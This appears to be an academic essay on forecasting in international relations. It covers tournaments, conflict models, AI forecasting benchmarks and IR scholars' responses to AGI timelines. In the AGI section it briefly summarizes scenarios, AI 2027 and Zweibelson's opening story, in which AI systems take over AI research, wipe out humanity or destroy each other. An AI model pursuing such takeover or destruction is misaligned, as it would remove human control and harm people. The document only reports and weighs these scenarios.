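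Ward's explanation for the shortage of forecasts in security studies is "two words: Kenneth Waltz". Waltz held that theories exist to explain, and Ward thinks this persuaded many scholars that explanation and prediction are separate activities. Ward also complains that virtually every article in the field now has a theory section, and that people attack statistical studies for having too little theory. A reviewer with these expectations might reject a forecast because it lacked a theory, without objecting to forecasting. The text Ward cites is Waltz's 1997 reply to a critic, written after realists had been told for several years that their theory had failed to predict the end of the Cold War. Waltz may have been defending a view he had long held, or he may have retreated to one that was easier to defend.

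Other scholars reject prediction because of what they think social science is for. In *Not Everyone Will Be Taken into the Future?*, Istomin (2024) finds that prediction fits poorly with three kinds of IR theory: normative theories, which ask what states ought to do; theories that aim to take accepted concepts apart; and interpretive theories, which study what events mean to the people involved. These traditions are unlikely to explain the shortage of forecasts in the leading journals. TRIP classified 58 percent of articles as positivist in 1980, meaning roughly that they treated claims about the world as testable, and 90 percent in 2006. Scholars who reject prediction on philosophical grounds were therefore losing space in these journals while they were supposed to be making the field wary of it. They may have more influence elsewhere, since authors at American institutions wrote 76 percent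 of the articles in TRIP's sample.

Istomin finds that theorists who do try to explain events are ambivalent about forecasting, and often argue that social life is unpredictable in principle. Gartzke gave a precise version of this argument in 1999. Suppose two states are bargaining over land worth 100, and one would accept any offer of at least 40 rather than fight. The other knows only that this minimum is between 30 and 50. It would avoid war by offering 45 but not by offering 35. Had it known the minimum, it could have offered 40 and avoided war. War therefore depends on information that even the state making the offer lacks, and an outside scholar can hardly expect to have it. Gleditsch accepts that this may limit forecasts of whether a crisis will end in war, but points out that scholars can still predict which pairs of states are likely to have a crisis.

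A more practical obstacle is that there are no data on the future, so a researcher who publishes a forecast may wait years to find out whether it was right. Miller's median of eight years is longer than most doctorates and longer than a junior professor in the United States usually has before a tenure decision. Gleditsch himself thinks it is good advice to steer students towards questions they can answer with existing evidence. Researchers usually withhold some past data from a model instead and test its predictions against them. This is a sound check, but the resulting articles use the word "prediction" without forecasting any future events.

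Ward lists five objections that forecasters usually hear:

1. The world is inherently unpredictable.
2. Forecasts would give more power to people who already have it.
3. A person can predict something without understanding it.
4. If people can predict a conflict, they will prevent it or start it, and the prediction will stop working.
5. Important changes are too slow for forecasts to capture.

None of the five arguments refers to the end of the Cold War. The failure to predict it may have made the first more persuasive, but scholars could accept all five without knowing about that failure.

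### The manuscripts nobody sees

All the counts start from articles that had already passed review. Suppose that journals accept 10 percent of manuscripts without predictions, and that 15 percent of published articles contain a prediction. Three very different situations would produce this result:

| Manuscripts submitted with a prediction | Acceptance rate for those manuscripts | Published articles with a prediction |
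|---|---|---|
| 8% | 20% | 15% |
| 15% | 10% | 15% |
| 30% | 4% | 15% |

Reviewers favor predictions in the first situation, are neutral in the second, and accept predictions less than half as often as other work in the third. Predictions make up about the same share of published work in all three, so readers can't tell from that share which situation is real.

There is no direct evidence from peer reviews. Gleditsch cites no referee reports or rejection rates, and the work of Fomin's team and Miller could not have included rejected manuscripts. Even a journal's complete records might not settle the question, because authors who expect reviewers to dislike forecasts will remove them before submitting. The journal would then reject few forecasts, and its reviewers would appear to tolerate them even if they didn't.

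An experiment could get around this. A researcher could send each reviewer one of two versions of a manuscript, identical except that one ends with a dated forecast, and compare their recommendations. If reviewers rated the version with the forecast lower, that would show an aversion to forecasting. To link the aversion to 1989, the researcher would still have to find out why reviewers rated it lower, perhaps by comparing those who were working in the field when the Wall fell with those who joined later.

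## How tournaments and conflict models entered the field

The experts in Tetlock's 2005 study, whose results gave reviewers a respectable reason to distrust political forecasts, had no training, no feedback and no reward for accuracy. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, started a four-year tournament to find out how accurate such forecasts could become under better conditions. If IR scholars were averse to forecasting because they believed nobody could do it, the tournament's results should have weakened that aversion.

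### How the Good Judgment Project won

Five research groups competed to forecast the answers to questions written by IARPA. Each group recruited its own forecasters and submitted a daily probability for every open question. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that after two years the Good Judgment Project was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups.

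IARPA wanted questions that mattered to American policy, had a clear test for the right answer and would usually resolve within a year. It left out events it thought less than 10 percent or more than 90 percent likely. One question was whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by September 30, 2011. Questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers at any time.

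Of the first 344 questions, 72 were conditional, the kind that Ray and Russett preferred. For example, forecasters estimated the probability that North Korea would carry out another nuclear test by March 2014 if the UN added names to its sanctions list, and the probability that it would do so if the UN did not. IARPA could score only the forecast for the case that came about. A forecaster who said 30 percent with new sanctions and 10 percent without them would never learn whether she was right about the difference, which is what a theorist cares about.

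The project recruited its forecasters through professional societies, research centers, alumni associations and science blogs. Eighty-three percent were men, 26 percent had doctorates, and the median age was 35. The project paid them at most a few hundred dollars a year, yet most spent several hours a week on the questions.

The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training. The training told them to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several opinions, to use statistical models where they could, and to beware of both overconfidence and excessive caution. Team members explained their forecasts and criticized each other's reasoning on a website, without meeting. Moore and colleagues compared how sure people were of their most likely answer with how often it was right:

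| | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Their abstract reports overall overconfidence of 3 percent, falling to 1 percent with training and teams, while the detailed results give 2.1 points overall. Both figures are far smaller than the overconfidence of Tetlock's earlier experts. Forecasters were still too confident when they claimed complete certainty. They were 100 percent sure in 7.8 percent of their forecasts, but only 84 percent of those came true, a worse record than for forecasts made at 95 percent. People who rated themselves as more expert on a question were no more accurate, and a second or third year in the tournament did not improve calibration.

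Training worked mainly by making forecasters less confident, and teams by making them right slightly more often, but neither made an ordinary forecaster much more accurate. The largest gain came from combining forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues attribute an advantage of roughly 10 percent each to recruitment, to training, and to teams or prediction markets, and a further 35 percent to better statistical weighting of the forecasts.

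The weighting discounted older forecasts and then pushed the average towards 0 or 1, which statisticians call extremizing. Suppose two people both start at 50 percent. Each then learns a different, independent fact that raises her estimate to 70 percent. Their average is 70 percent, but someone who knew both facts would be more confident than that. A simple correction is

adjusted p = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

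With a = 2, an average of 0.7 becomes 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84, which is the probability that someone with both facts should give. If the two had read the same newspaper, the correction would make them overconfident, so the right value of a depends on how much their information overlaps. The project's best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent in 86.2 percent of all daily forecasts. They beat the simple average of people working alone without training by 60 percent and the other groups by 40 percent.

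Each year the project also moved its top 2 percent of forecasters into elite teams of "superforecasters". Their accuracy held up, although some of the experts the project consulted had expected it to fall back towards the average, as it would if they had just been lucky. In the second year they beat the target that IARPA had set for the fourth. This is good evidence of skill, though some of their success may have come from being called superforecasters and working with other top forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues had not yet tested how the same people would have done without being told they were special.

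### Whether precise probabilities carry information

Before President Kennedy approved the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, his military chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30 percent. They wrote to him that it had "a fair chance", and he took this as encouragement. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, use the story to introduce what they call an "aversion to clear probabilistic reasoning" throughout foreign policy analysis. They think many scholars are just as reluctant as officials. They say the usual defence is that world politics is too complex for meaningful precision, or that numbers create an illusion of rigour. The common account describes a similar aversion, but they do not include the failure of 1989 among the reasons for it.

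They tested the defence on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 members of the Good Judgment Project made on 380 questions. If the exact numbers are arbitrary, rounding them should do no harm. American intelligence reports use several vocabularies that amount to rounding. Verbs such as "we assess" mean only that something is more likely than not, which sorts probabilities into two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence make three bins, and official lists of phrases make seven, compared with 101 for whole percentages.

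Rounding to these coarser scales consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule, and forecasters didn't need unusual education or numeracy to benefit from precision. The cost of rounding follows from the Brier score. If the true chance of an event is p and a person states q, her expected score is

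p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

and the second term is the cost of stating the wrong number. If an analyst means 95 percent and her reader hears 75, the cost is 0.04. With seven equal bins, no probability is more than about 7 points from the middle of its bin, so the cost is at most about 0.005. That sounds negligible, but the same scale would treat a 1 percent risk of war and a 13 percent risk as the same thing.

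*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser 2017) reports experiments with national security professionals. Participants who received numerical estimates became less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the least accurate. The two articles appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* and *International Organization*, both leading IR journals.

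### Forecasting conflict with models

A separate group of researchers forecasts wars and coups with statistical models. The US government set up the Political Instability Task Force in 1995, long before IARPA's tournament. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues presented the task force's best-known model in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010). They compared countries where instability broke out between 1955 and 2003 with countries that stayed stable, and looked for differences visible two years before the outbreak. The model needed only a few variables and was more than 80 percent accurate. The strongest warning sign was a partial democracy split into hostile factions.

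Accuracy of 80 percent means less than it seems to when the event is rare. Suppose instability will break out in 5 of 165 countries, and a model classifies 80 percent of each group correctly. It flags 4 of the 5, but also 32 of the 160 that stay stable. Only 4 of its 36 warnings, or 11 percent, are right. Someone who predicted stability everywhere would be right about 97 percent of the time but would give no warnings. The model's warnings can still be useful, because a flagged country is about 14 times as likely to become unstable as an unflagged one. A slide presentation from Parus Analytics calls the task force's accuracy similar to the 80 to 85 percent of superforecasters, but the two results come from very different kinds of question.

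Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, ran Goldstone and colleagues' model on later years and found that it performed relatively poorly. Goldstone and colleagues had checked it against 1995–2004, which turned out to be the period in which it worked best. The Arab uprisings of 2010–11 explain only part of the decline. Models of nonviolent uprisings and of armed conflict had similar problems. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time, and they warn researchers not to treat a successful prediction as proof of the theory behind it.

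Researchers who submit their forecasts before the events can avoid being misled by a favourable test period. VIEWS, a conflict early-warning system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, holds competitions that require this. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams from political science, statistics and economics forecast deaths in armed conflict. The teams had until the end of June 2024 to submit forecasts for every country and every month from July 2024 to June 2025. According to one entry, *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), the organizers stored the forecasts securely until the outcomes were known, and the German foreign ministry paid for the contest.

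An earlier VIEWS competition required teams to predict the change in the number of deaths. This one required them to predict the number itself and state their uncertainty. A single best guess of zero is right for most countries in most months, but it doesn't distinguish Norway from a country where a ceasefire may collapse. Others can use and score a forecast that instead gives a 90 percent chance of no deaths and a 2 percent chance of more than 500.

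### Registering a theory's predictions

Superforecasters and statistical models can both be accurate without anyone spelling out a theory. Miller wants to test the theories themselves, and proposes that scholars register predictions in three steps:

1. List every known case that the theory covers, so that nobody can choose only the easy ones. For each, state the values of the causes and the outcome they should produce.
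2. Post the list on a public registry that logs every later change.
3. Once the outcomes are known, score them by a method named in advance, against a baseline such as a rival theory, a language model's predictions or a coin toss.

Many experimental researchers already register their hypotheses, but they publish after they have the results. Miller wants journals to publish predictions before the results are known. Otherwise, an author predicting events eight years ahead, the median in the IR articles Miller examined, would have to wait that long to publish.

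A weakness of his scoring rule is that a case counts neither for nor against the theory if a cause turns out to have a different value from the one registered. This is fair to a theory of the form "if X, then Y", but forecasting X is often the hard part. A theory whose predictions about Europe apply only if NATO dissolves could go unscored for decades. The register would at least show how many predictions were never tested.

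Miller argues that authors gain even from a missed prediction, because it shows where to repair a theory. He also expects registration to prevent arguments like the one over Caplan's bet on deaths in France, because the scoring rule would be on record. It is unclear how many IR scholars have registered a prediction since he published the proposal in 2024.

### Machine forecasters

AI systems can now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on tournament-style questions. Early claims that they could do so relied on tests using events that had already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such studies, questions these claims because information about the outcome can leak into the test. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet, and the best language models at the time did worse on it than superforecasters. They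 were still modestly behind in October 2025, when Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, gets forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events, so answering them depends less on looking up data.

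Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' work, disputed the result within weeks. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The machines answer newer questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores statistically for difficulty, and it concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The company also suspects that the machines copy market prices, noting that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The copier line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) gives this suspicion some support, finding that none of 527 entrants, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the market price.

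The complaint about old human scores is much weaker now, because the forecasting site Metaculus tests bots and professionals on the same new questions and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The last gap is well within chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The political scientist Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on political questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, now puts them close to top human performance, though he has since started working with a company that builds them.

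The remaining doubts are about the questions used to test machines. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes the main benchmarks for including questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that machines equal or beat top human forecasters on standard questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the things still to be tested. Conditional forecasts are the kind that many IR scholars think their field should make.

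### Political scientists against crowds and machines

In July 2026, Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, compared all three kinds of forecaster in *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026): 568 political scientists, the Metaculus crowd, and three AI systems (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch). The political scientists answered anonymously, as in TRIP's polls, but gave probabilities. Their earlier forecasts had been too pessimistic, so Bright Line Watch adjusted the new ones to account for this.

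The forecasts were roughly the same on four of the six questions. For example, all the forecasts of the chance that the government would suspend habeas corpus (the right to challenge detention in court) in 2027–28 were between 4 and 11 percent. They differed on whether at least two losing candidates in close races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026. The adjusted expert forecast was 14 percent and the crowd's was 17, while the machines' ranged from 26 to 42. They also differed on whether the administration would tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order. The crowd's forecast was 45 percent, while those of the experts and machines were between 11 and 24.

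On a longer list of questions, which had no expert forecasts, the crowd and the typical AI system agreed closely about 2027–28 (a correlation of 0.88) but much less about 2025–26 (0.30). Much of the disagreement about 2025–26 arose because they differed on what had already happened. For example, the crowd gave a 7 percent chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign. Two of the AI systems cited a former vice admiral who had already filed to run for Congress, and Metaculus resolved the question as yes. Finding that filing took good research rather than foresight, but good research also helps with real forecasts.

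The comparison does not yet show who is most accurate, because most of the 2025–26 questions stay open until December 31, 2026, and six questions would be too few to rank anybody. The forecasts also date from different weeks, Mantic's from mid-June and the crowd's from August, according to Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). The questions are about American politics, but a similar exercise with TRIP's panel of IR scholars would be easy to run.

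### What the scores leave out

IR theories often concern decades, while most tournament questions close within months. The best evidence that people can forecast over longer periods is Tetlock's own 25-year study, in which nuclear specialists did well, but it rested on very few events. Nobody has shown that an hour of training or a weighting formula still improves forecasts that far ahead. Conflict modellers have attempted long-range forecasts anyway, as in *Predicting armed conflict, 2010–2050*, which Håvard Hegre and colleagues published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2013.

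A question also needs an outcome that a judge can record. Friedman and colleagues call this the main difference between IARPA's list and the questions that officials face. No judge can rule on whether American credibility has declined. Forecasters can replace such a question with several smaller ones, such as whether an ally will start a nuclear weapons program or whether Chinese and Japanese ships will exchange fire, but scholars can disagree about whether those events have much to do with credibility.

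IARPA's other rule, which matters more to the argument about 1989, excluded any event it thought less than 10 percent likely, and therefore most of the great surprises. A question in 1987 about whether the Soviet Union would break up by 1991 would almost certainly have been excluded. The tournament showed that people can forecast ordinary events in world politics much better than Tetlock's first experts did, but it provides little evidence about whether they can forecast the kind of event that embarrassed the field.

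Scoring predictions of rare events is difficult because a single miss may be bad luck. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the standard answer, which is to pool many judgments. Miller would do the same for theories, adding new cases to the register as they arise. This can work for civil wars, but there have been too few wars between great powers to pool. Miller also cites Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann's 2017 essay in *Science*, *Predicting armed conflict: Time to adjust our expectations?*, on a more practical limit. Machine-learning models need machine-readable data, which do not exist for many important political subjects.

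Good Judgment's better scores give reviewers no reason to change their minds if they dislike forecasts because they hold, with Waltz, that the purpose of a theory is to explain. A crowd's forecast of a 30 percent chance of war doesn't show what is causing the danger or how to reduce it. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that rival schools of thought agree in advance on which outcomes would count against each of them, and then stake their reputations on the results. A tournament would then test explanations, but only if the rivals took part.

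### A specialty, or a new standard for everyone

Forecasting now has an established place in political science. In 2017, the *Journal of Peace Research* published a group of forecasting articles with an introduction by Hegre and colleagues. General journals have also published such work, including the two articles on numerical probabilities and the article by Bowlsby and colleagues in the *British Journal of Political Science*.

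Scholars of elections have gone further, publishing dated point predictions under their own names in a peer-reviewed journal. *PS: Political Science & Politics*, a journal of the American Political Science Association, devoted a special issue to predictions of the 2026 midterms (Kenny and Leiter 2026, *Introduction to Forecasting the 2026 US Midterm Elections Special Issue at PS*). *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (Scott 2026) summarized the predictions on October 15, before the vote. Every forecaster expected the Democrats to win the House, and most expected a narrow Republican victory in the Senate. Elections are easier to forecast this way than wars because they happen on schedule, there is plenty of past data and the result arrives within weeks.

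Tournaments do not explain all of this. The task force's work began in 1995, and Hegre's forecast to 2050 appeared while IARPA's tournament was still running. A small group of researchers also wrote many of the articles. Tetlock and Mellers co-wrote both the study of calibration and the 2018 study of precision, and Hegre leads much of the work on conflict.

Editors can send manuscripts about forecasting to reviewers who forecast, but most IR manuscripts are about other subjects, such as alliances or sanctions, and go to specialists in those subjects. If one of these manuscripts ends with a dated prediction, its reviewers may never have read a tournament study. It is unclear whether editors have given such reviewers any guidance on predictions, or how many doctoral programs teach students to make and score them. Miller wrote in 2024 that the discipline still expected far less rigor in tests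 of whether a theory predicts than in tests of whether it explains. The count he relied on ends in 2014, before the tournament was over, so extending it by ten years would show whether ordinary articles have begun to include checkable predictions.

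## How IR scholars have answered AI timelines and takeoff arguments

The best-known forecasts of AGI come from people who build AI or used to. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that AGI would bring a decisive military advantage. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and, by 2030, either greatly improve human life or wipe out humanity.

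These works make three claims that a reader can accept or reject separately. The first is the timeline, a predicted date for AGI. The second is the takeoff argument, which holds that progress will speed up. Companies already use AI to help write the software for the next generation of AI, and if machines could do all of that work, each generation could build a better one sooner. The third is that the first country to get AGI would dominate the others. IR scholars are best equipped to judge this last claim, and most of their responses address it.

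### A test for aversion

A scholar who dismisses "AGI by 2027" may distrust forecasts in general or may just think this one is wrong. Three features of an objection would point to a general distrust:

1. It targets the date and not the mechanism. Someone who dislikes forecasts should object to "by 2027" even if she has no quarrel with the argument that AI could speed up AI research.
2. It appeals to the record of forecasts, such as the failure of 1989 or Tetlock's scores.
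3. It applies equally to sceptical forecasts. If nobody can know when AGI will arrive, nobody can know that it won't arrive before 2050.

An objection with all three features would be good evidence of forecasting aversion, while one with none of them more likely comes from a view about AI. The test misses scholars who dislike forecasts so much that they never write about the subject.

### Three answers in one volume

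In September 2025, the American research organization RAND and Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs center, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a set of commissioned papers by specialists in AI and in international security. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree widely about when artificial general intelligence might arrive.

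Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. She argues that the danger lies in the period before it arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals have and may assume the worst. A faster race in which governments could watch each other's progress might therefore be safer. She gives no calculation for the 15 to 30 years, though the number matters to her argument because, if uncertainty causes wars, thirty years of it is much more dangerous than two.

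Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He expects this because more computing power and data have kept producing better systems, and because companies now also train models by trial and error, which can take them past human ability on tasks where success can be checked. He worries that competition at this speed will make companies and governments cut corners on safety.

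James Fearon, a leading theorist of war, writes that his arguments do not depend critically on how soon AGI arrives. He argues that even with a superintelligence, a country trying to escape nuclear deterrence would have to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop nearly all of them from reaching its cities. Either would require thousands of pieces of hardware and software to work the first time, with no realistic test beforehand. If a strike depended on 1,000 independent steps that each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the chance that all of them worked would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The rival could lower the odds further with decoys, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country in advance.

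Fearon also comes closest to IR's older argument about prediction. He argues that AGI will never be able to make point predictions about complex events, such as whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because it would need too much information and small interactions could change the outcome. He cites his own chapter in a 1996 book, co-edited by Tetlock, about counterfactuals, or what would have happened if events had gone differently. He doesn't use Tetlock's forecasting scores. Fearon doubts that anyone can predict a war, but he doesn't extend that doubt to forecasts about AI.

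The volume shows that an IR scholar can find a publisher for work on AGI, but it is weak evidence of how the discipline's editors and funders treat such work, because the papers did not need approval from a journal's editor and reviewers or a government grant panel. Gifts from donors including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, both long concerned about risks from AI, partly funded RAND's part of the project.

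### Leaving the date to others

Perry World House followed the volume with a conference on October 6–7, 2025. Henry and Shattuck (2025) report in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* that participants criticized the idea of an "AGI race" because nobody had defined its timeline, its measures of progress or what winning would mean. A panel expected AGI to emerge gradually and reinforce existing power relations. Participants still gave forecasts, as scholars did in TRIP's snap polls, when a short survey asked how long a company would take to develop something widely recognized as AGI. Their answers included two to three years, four to five years and "never".

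Three essays accompanied the conference report. In one of them, *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) writes that as a scholar of international security he is not equipped to say with confidence how likely AGI is in the near future. He instead discusses what would follow if someone built it. He writes that AGI might make better decisions than people and would certainly make faster ones, and he discusses each advantage in turn.

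Weisiger's argument about better decisions comes from game theory. Suppose an attacker can take either of two roads and the defender can block only one. If the defender flips a coin, the attacker gets through half the time, however clever she is. Weisiger argues that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable in this way, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. In 1940, Germany defeated France partly by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come. If French and British generals had noticed sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the German army. AGI might have identified the attack as Germany's best option, but the attack could still have failed.

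Weisiger expects speed to be less decisive than it sounds because each innovation prompts a response. In Ukraine, both sides counter drones with jamming and netting. A military that used AGI would keep losing expensive equipment, and how fast factories could replace it would limit what the military could do. Nuclear weapons would still deter attacks on the core interests of the states that have them. Even a decisive battlefield victory might not achieve its political aim, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. He concludes that the first country with AGI would gain less than many people expect, so countries would have little reason to race for it in secret or to attack a rival that was close to building it.

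In the game-theory argument, flipping a coin protects a defender only if she knows about all the roads. If AGI finds a third one, the attacker gets through every time until the defender learns of it, and two times in three after that. Weisiger thinks something like this is most plausible in cyberwarfare, where an AI might find weaknesses that people have missed, but he says states can disconnect critical systems from the network. He does not discuss a takeoff, in which AI would keep finding new roads faster than people could block them.

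Weisiger meets only the third part of the test. He criticizes the step from AGI to military dominance, but not the date or the takeoff mechanism. He mentions neither 1989 nor Tetlock, and he does not appeal to the record of AI forecasts. He does treat both sides alike, claiming neither that AGI is near nor that it is far away. He may decline to say because he dislikes forecasting, but his stated reason, that he is not an expert on AI, is believable. He makes confident predictions on his own subject, for example that nuclear weapons will continue to deter.

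His claims have the "if X, then Y" form that Ray and Russett defended against Gaddis, and others have used it too. In its August 2026 report on competition between the United States and China, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, stipulates a world in which AGI exists or is imminent, without judging whether it will emerge. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, start from the possibility that "technology futurists are right" and ask whether a country might go to war over AGI. Another version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports that the probability of an attack is low in three scenarios, but relatively higher if a country is trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than if it is trying to stop a rival from getting one.

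Conditional work of this kind stays useful whichever timeline proves right. But to judge how much it matters, a government also needs to know how likely the condition is, and scholars who leave the date to others don't estimate that. Suppose AGI would raise the chance of a major war by 2 percentage points. If AGI is 90 percent likely within ten years, the added risk is 1.8 points, which would justify a large effort to reduce it. If AGI is 1 percent likely in that time, the added risk is 0.02 points.

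### Comparing AGI with earlier technologies

Erin Dumbacher (2025), a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, avoids the question of timing by asking what kind of technology AGI would be. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, she classes it with the internet, radio and automation, which affect war through information and must be connected to other equipment before they can destroy anything. She points out that governments have signed treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but have mostly managed information technologies through standards or voluntary measures, or not at all. She therefore expects no new kind of international agreement on AGI.

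This is a forecast, and it starts from how often similar things have happened before, as the Good Judgment Project taught its forecasters to do. The result depends on which things count as similar. A forecaster who compared AGI with biological weapons, because it might help people make them, would expect a treaty. Dumbacher's two groups are also less tidy than she suggests. The regulations that govern radio frequencies are a binding treaty, while autonomous weapons, which she puts in the other group, are covered only by a political declaration. She gives no date for AGI and cites neither 1989 nor Tetlock.

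In *War and peace in the age of AI* (2024), Sticher argued that the debate over whether AI is a revolution or hype distracts from a quieter change already under way. She expects AI to give leaders better information about their adversaries' intentions and actions. If she is right, AI would affect the bargaining problem Gartzke described, in which states fight because one doesn't know the least the other would accept. She gives no date, but her prediction is bold, and most writers on AI and information expect the opposite because of fake videos and propaganda.

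The *RUSI Journal*, a British defence journal, asked several experts whether existing IR theories could help explain AI's effects on geopolitics. The responses included Watts's *Why International Relations Scholars Should Approach AI with Caution* and Amuso's *Do We Really Need International Relations Theories to Plan for AI?*. A scholar could answer the journal's question, and advise caution, without having a view on when AGI will arrive.

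### Accepting a short timeline

Ben Zweibelson, a military theorist, expects AGI within a decade. His book *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by Marine Corps University Press, opens with a story in which OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026, China follows in 2027, and in 2030 the two countries' systems destroy each other and most modern technology. He argues that military thinkers need a new philosophy of war, because AGI could fight in ways that people wouldn't notice or understand.

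He sorts opinion into three "tribes". "Boomers" think AI will remain a tool under human control, "doomers" expect it to destroy or enslave humanity, and "groomers" think careful management can make it enormously beneficial. The label "boomer" is a taunt, but he backs it with the record of past forecasts. He cites an old survey in which 41 percent of experts said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and says AI has since passed the sceptics' barriers almost as fast as they could set new ones.

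This reverses the common account, since failed predictions can make people distrust claims that something will never happen as well as claims that it will happen soon. Deciding which kind of claim deserves more distrust would take a fair count of failures on both sides, which Zweibelson doesn't provide.

### "Approximately zero"

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, wrote the most hostile of the three conference essays, *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). He compares talk of AGI to religious prophecy about the end of the world, and puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero".

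He argues first that definitions of AGI are "all over the map", and second that AI companies, defence contractors and government offices all gain financially when people believe AGI is near. He cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that investment in American data centers will reach $3 trillion by 2029. He also thinks that scenarios such as *AI 2027* look precise but rest on dubious assumptions.

Lindsay also applies a point from logic to a book on AI by Henry Kissinger, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and others. Kissinger and his co-authors expect AI to create both order and chaos, and to leave leaders unable to trust their intelligence reports while machines kill with great precision. Contradictory premises can prove any claim. If P is true, then "P or Q" is true for any Q, and if P is also false, Q must be true. Lindsay suggests that this is why people can attach any hope or fear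 to AGI. The logic is valid, but his examples aren't strict contradictions, since the same technology could help people forge documents and guide missiles. Confusion in a book about AGI also doesn't affect whether somebody builds it.

Lindsay's argument rests mainly on a theory of what machines lack. He takes it from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that "computers don't give a damn". An AI system can collect data, fill in missing information and fire a weapon, but in Lindsay's view it has no stake in the result and cannot commit itself to anything. He concludes that only people can supply the goals and values that guide a military decision.

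On the three-part test, Lindsay seems even less averse to forecasting than Weisiger. He mocks the date, but he mainly objects to the idea that a machine of this kind could exist, and he calls taking people out of AI development "a big if". He comes closest to objecting to forecasts as such when he complains about false precision. He mentions neither 1989 nor Tetlock. He plainly fails the third part, because he replaces the optimists' forecast with his own. He also predicts that investors may soon abandon AI and set off a financial crisis.

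These scholars do remember one forecasting failure, the fear of cyberwar. Lindsay says officials exaggerated the threat of catastrophic cyberattacks and paid too little attention to ordinary espionage. Weisiger notes that no cyberattack has disabled a whole society as people once feared, even in Ukraine. Henry and Shattuck report that conference speakers also drew the parallel with cyberwar. In each case the bad forecasts came from outside IR, so these scholars learn to distrust people who sell technology and don't consider the field's own record.

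### Scoring the sceptic

Lindsay's "approximately zero" can be scored if we treat it as a 1 percent chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2041. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, his Brier score is 0.01² = 0.0001. If it does, his score is 0.99² = 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. A forecast of 20 percent would score 0.04 or 0.64, respectively. Lindsay would have the better expected score if the true chance is below 10.5 percent, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

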